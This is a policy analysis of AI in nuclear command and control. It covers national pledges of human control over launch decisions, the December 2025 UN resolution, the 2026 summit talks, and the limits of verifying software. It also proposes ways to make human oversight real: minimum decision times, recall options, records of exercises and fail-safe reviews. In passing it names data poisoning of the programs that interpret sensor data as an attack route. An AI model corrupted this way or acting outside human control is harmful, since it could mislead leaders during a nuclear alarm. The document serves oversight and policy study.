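In their essay of 11 August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made Russia's threats "more credible and effective". They call the changes of 9 to 13 percentage points "meaningful but modest" and say that automation is far from a panacea for coercion. They acknowledge that MPs did not find automated threats more believable.

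The essay's two main figures come from different groups: a 13-point rise in the threat's credibility among the public and a 9-point fall in MPs' support for defending Estonia. Neither the MPs nor the second public sample showed a significant effect on both measures. The evidence supports the claim that an automated threat might sometimes move opinion a little further than an ordinary nuclear threat, but it does not establish that automation reliably makes blackmail work.

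In the podcast episode *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, released two weeks after the essay, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss what automation could mean for the United States and its adversaries. The essay recommends that NATO use wargames to prepare its response to an automated threat. This seems sensible even if no one builds such a machine, because NATO might have only hours to decide whether the threat was a bluff.

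Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating nuclear launches and think most leaders would refuse. They expect the temptation to be strongest for a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack or is already losing a conventional war. A losing country would switch the machine on when its sensors were tracking the most missiles and aircraft, and when some of those sensors might already have been destroyed.

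## Promises of human control and whether they can be checked

The United States, Britain, France and China have each publicly promised that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If every government kept such a promise, nobody would build the machine in the Estonian scenario. But the promises differ in what they cover, and a rival has few ways to check whether a government is keeping its promise.

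### Who has promised what

The American, British and French promises are the broadest. In a 2022 joint statement, which Depp and Scharre discuss, the three governments agreed to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. The fuller British and French wording covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to checking a warning and preparing a leader's options.

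The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, this phrase has historically meant that people verify the command system's information and deal with the system's faults, as well as decide whether to launch.

China's promise is narrower. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not cover the information used to make that decision. The former American officials who spoke to ChinaTalk treated the agreement as only a starting point.

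| Country | Public promise of human control | Vote on the UN resolution of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Informing and executing decisions (2022), the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Against |
| Britain and France | Informing and executing decisions | Against |
| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
| Russia | No public support for the US–China position | Against |
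| North Korea, Israel | None cited in the resolution | Against |
| India, Pakistan | None cited in the resolution | Not against |

Russia resists commitments that would limit its military freedom of action, according to VietTimes' *Ông Trump, ông Tập và ông Putin có thể cùng bàn cách*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily publish a policy on who controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. This does not establish that North Korea has an automatic launch system, because it may mean that officers would act on orders given in advance.

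An American president can replace a posture review without asking Congress, so some people want the promise of human control written into law. Guerra, in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues for codifying human oversight because AI brings automation bias and shorter decision times. The American defence act for 2025 partly does this by calling for a human in the loop. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have forbidden federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed. A spending ban is easier to enforce than a statement of principle because Congress examines budgets. It would be less effective against software, since a small change to an existing program might cost almost nothing.

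### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they apply those policies.

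The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained, and so must India and Pakistan if "nuclear weapons states" includes them.

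The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a text whose main demand they had already accepted, so the vote is a poor guide to their policy. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. Their objection to resolution 80/23 was therefore probably about nuclear policy. Resolution 80/23 begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on deterrence.

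The United States opposed both resolutions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the country had supported a similar text on military AI in 2024 but now feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian research institute ORF, describes this one as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

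### Talks in 2026

President Xi visited the White House in September 2026. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement included enforcement or verification.

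A more specific agreement then seemed possible. On 11 November, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a report that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating control of AI in the nuclear field. One unnamed source considered the subject a fairly safe choice for a summit because it fitted existing policies.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI or human control. If the earlier report was right, even a promise two of them had already made was too difficult to include. The three countries could still discuss it in the planned dialogue.

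Two days later, a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended with a promise of further talks within two years. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The talks covered conventional weapons, but binding rules might also have limited the armed drones and swarms that could threaten nuclear forces.

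### What the promises leave out

The promises deal mainly with independence from instruction. They have much less to do with speed, endurance or consistency.

| Property of the machine | US–China statement | British and French policy | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Not covered | No minimum time | Mentions shorter response times as a danger, but sets no minimum |
| Endurance | Allows uncrewed nuclear patrols | Allows them if people control their use | Allows them under human control and oversight |
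| Consistency of warnings and advice | Not covered | Covered where the information is critical to a decision | Covered within the nuclear command system |
| Independence from instruction | Rules out a machine's decision to launch | Rules it out | Rules it out |

A government could keep the US–China promise and still leave a leader very little to decide. Suppose a program classifies a signal as an attack and drafts three responses, all of them nuclear strikes. The president has four minutes to choose one, and an uncrewed bomber on patrol carries it out. This would satisfy the promise because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball warns that a list of options written by an algorithm may leave out more creative responses, and the US–China statement does not prohibit such a list. The British and French wording might require people to check the program's assessment and options,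 but only if the government regarded them as "critical".

The promises also don't prevent predelegation, since an officer given launch authority in advance is still a human. They don't apply to conventional operations against nuclear forces either. The New Republic points out that assurances about a human in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations. A state could use AI to track a rival's mobile launchers and destroy them with conventional missiles, without anyone deciding to use nuclear weapons.

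The word "informing" may already matter in practice. In the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. This is better evidence of use than a contractor's job advertisement, but the command also does non-nuclear work, and the quotation does not identify the data. If any of that data reaches a president during an alarm, the American promise should apply to the software that processed it.

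### What human control would require in practice

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on a machine's assessments, or have so little time that they must.

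A government could set a minimum time, say five minutes, between the leader receiving the evidence and the forces accepting a launch order. In the earlier illustration, a 30-minute missile flight left 18 minutes for a decision, so this rule would be easy to follow. A 12-minute flight left none, so the government would have to give up launching on warning or shorten its other procedures by five minutes. Between India and Pakistan, where a flight may last only five minutes, the rule would amount to a promise to retaliate only after the attack. Governments would therefore be most reluctant to accept a minimum time where they have the least time to judge a warning, because it would restrict them most there.

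For satellite and radar data to provide independent confirmation, different teams would have to build the programs that interpret each source and train them on separate data. Otherwise an enemy could corrupt both programs by tampering with shared training data. Kimball's speech lists this technique, called data poisoning, among the dangers.

The people in the chain also need to be able to refuse an order or recall a weapon. Only bombers and slow weapons such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo leave time for a recall. A useful promise would state how long after launch each can be recalled and what it does if it loses contact.

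Exercises would need many planted errors to prove much. If officers rejected all 30 wrong recommendations in an exercise, their true rate of accepting wrong advice could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would have to reject about 300 in a row to show that the rate was below 1 per cent. A software update might then introduce a kind of error they had never seen, making the earlier results unreliable as a guide.

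Even a long series of tests would be incomplete. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He regards exercises and wargames as crucial but insufficient, and thinks there may be no better case for precaution. That would mean keeping a tool out of the nuclear command system until its supporters had shown it was safe, rather than using it until a critic found a fault.

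Records would make it possible to check the other safeguards. They should include each sensor's data, the program's version and advice, the name of the person who approved the advice and how long that person took. Suppose that in 200 recorded exercises, officers accepted every assessment the program gave them, usually within five seconds, including ten that were errors planted as a test. Those officers would not be exercising human control, even if the regulations required it.

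### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear systems. Isabelle Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that take account of AI. Past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used. She argues these assumptions may no longer hold.

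AI could also be hard for reviewers to find. She describes it as interacting across nuclear systems rather than being contained in one piece of hardware, and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting among its uses. A review of the launch system alone could miss a program that sorted intelligence reports, even if a president later relied on those reports to conclude that an attack was coming. Reviewers would have to trace such information from the sensor to the president and ask at each step what would happen if the program were wrong.

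Few people are qualified to check promises of human control. Williams notes that the builders of the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need experts in both fields, and the companies that build the models would have to share technical details they usually protect.

A government can hold a fail-safe review without negotiating with anyone or revealing its secrets to a rival. The review could make an accident less likely, but it would do little to reassure a rival who could not read the results. Governments could at least announce that they had completed one and describe the general rules they adopted, much as resolution 80/23 asks. A military organisation might also choose reviewers who were unlikely to criticise it, so the reviewers' independence matters as much as their expertise.

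### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, take a long time to build and stay where someone puts them. A launch program has none of these features, so a technician could remove an automatic mode before an inspection and restore it from a copy minutes later. To prove that no such program existed, a government would have to let inspectors examine every computer that could send a launch order, and it would probably be unwilling to give a rival that access.

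Cryptography offers limited help. An inspector could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever someone alters the program, and check it again a year later without seeing the program itself. A match would confirm that the stored copy was the same, but not that the warning centre was running it or that no other computer could order a launch.

Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion article by a former officer in the American nuclear command centre, argues that treaties should deal with observable behaviour. It dismisses inspection of every line of code as a "fantasy". Several kinds of behaviour are visible from outside.

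| What a rival can observe | What it may reveal | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Aircraft without cockpits at a base that stores nuclear weapons | Whether an optionally crewed bomber has anyone on board |
| Exercises | Whether commanders and crews take part, and how long orders take | Whether they would follow the same procedure in a war |
| Alert levels | Submarines leaving port and bombers dispersing | How much evidence officers need before recommending a launch |
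| Published procedures | Which actions officially need a person's approval | Whether officers follow the rules |

These observations are easy to misread. American intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 rehearsal of Perimeter, but the launches looked like an ordinary test. Observers learn more if the government holding an exercise explains it in advance and invites questions afterwards.

The Townhall article also proposes a ban on AI-directed strikes against nuclear command and warning systems. The ban would address a danger that the human-control promises leave out, but it would be hard to check before a war because the same targeting program could select either a radar or an ammunition store.

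### Restraint and agreement

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends that governments acknowledge how hard AI agreements are to verify and manage the risks by limiting themselves. This advice is strongest for automatic launch, because a machine that fired on a false alarm would bring retaliation on the country that built it. A government that refuses to build one is therefore safer from that mistake whatever its rival does.

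Self-restraint is much less attractive where AI offers an advantage. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that states may remain inclined to deepen AI integration in the hope of gaining an advantage, and that fear of falling behind may push them further. A navy that stopped using AI to search for submarines would find fewer and could not tell whether its rival had stopped too. This may explain why governments have promised to avoid automatic launch, which few of them want anyway, but have promised nothing about surveillance.

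Agreements can still help if a rival can easily observe the behaviour they cover. Heather Williams of CSIS thinks advance notice of missile launches would be the easiest substantive step for China, Russia and the United States, according to VietTimes. China drew criticism in July 2026 for testing a submarine-launched missile without giving other countries the usual notice. Satellites would detect an unannounced launch within minutes, so a violation would be obvious. Advance notice would also give warning officers a reason to doubt an alarm that matched an announced test.

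The Townhall article calls arms control without verification "theater". That seems too harsh for a promise of human control, because a government can make one without giving up any weapon it needs for retaliation. The promise also gives officers and legislators a reason to object to a proposed automatic system. But a government would be wrong to make its own forces more vulnerable because it trusted a promise it could not check.

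Depp and Scharre want the United States to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on AI and on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles, and to develop its own policies further even if Russia and China refuse. The American declaration they proposed on uncrewed vehicles could later become the text of a treaty, and rivals could immediately begin watching American bases for violations.

### What New START's expiry changes

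New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor, as Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also provided for inspections, data exchanges and notifications, though inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty had no rules about software or who could order a launch, so its expiry removed no legal requirement for human control.

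The expiry of New START affects some new delivery systems more than others. The treaty defined a heavy bomber by its range and weapons and did not mention a crew, so an uncrewed long-range bomber would presumably have counted towards its limits. A hypersonic glider on an intercontinental missile was covered because the missile counted. No treaty now limits how many of these bombers or gliders the United States or Russia may deploy.

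Russia's Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik cruise missile did not fit the treaty's existing categories. Either government could bring questions about a new kind of strategic weapon to a joint commission, but Washington and Moscow disagreed about whether the treaty should apply to these two. Its expiry therefore mainly removed a forum for discussing them, since it had not placed a firm limit on them.

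A successor does not look close. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen declaration set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may leave some room for talks.

A new treaty could limit unusual weapons without inspections of their software. The submarine *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six Poseidon torpedoes, so a treaty allowing Russia two such submarines would limit it to about twelve torpedoes at sea at once. Satellites could count the submarines in port or under construction, but the treaty would still need a separate rule against launching Poseidon from the shore or the seabed.
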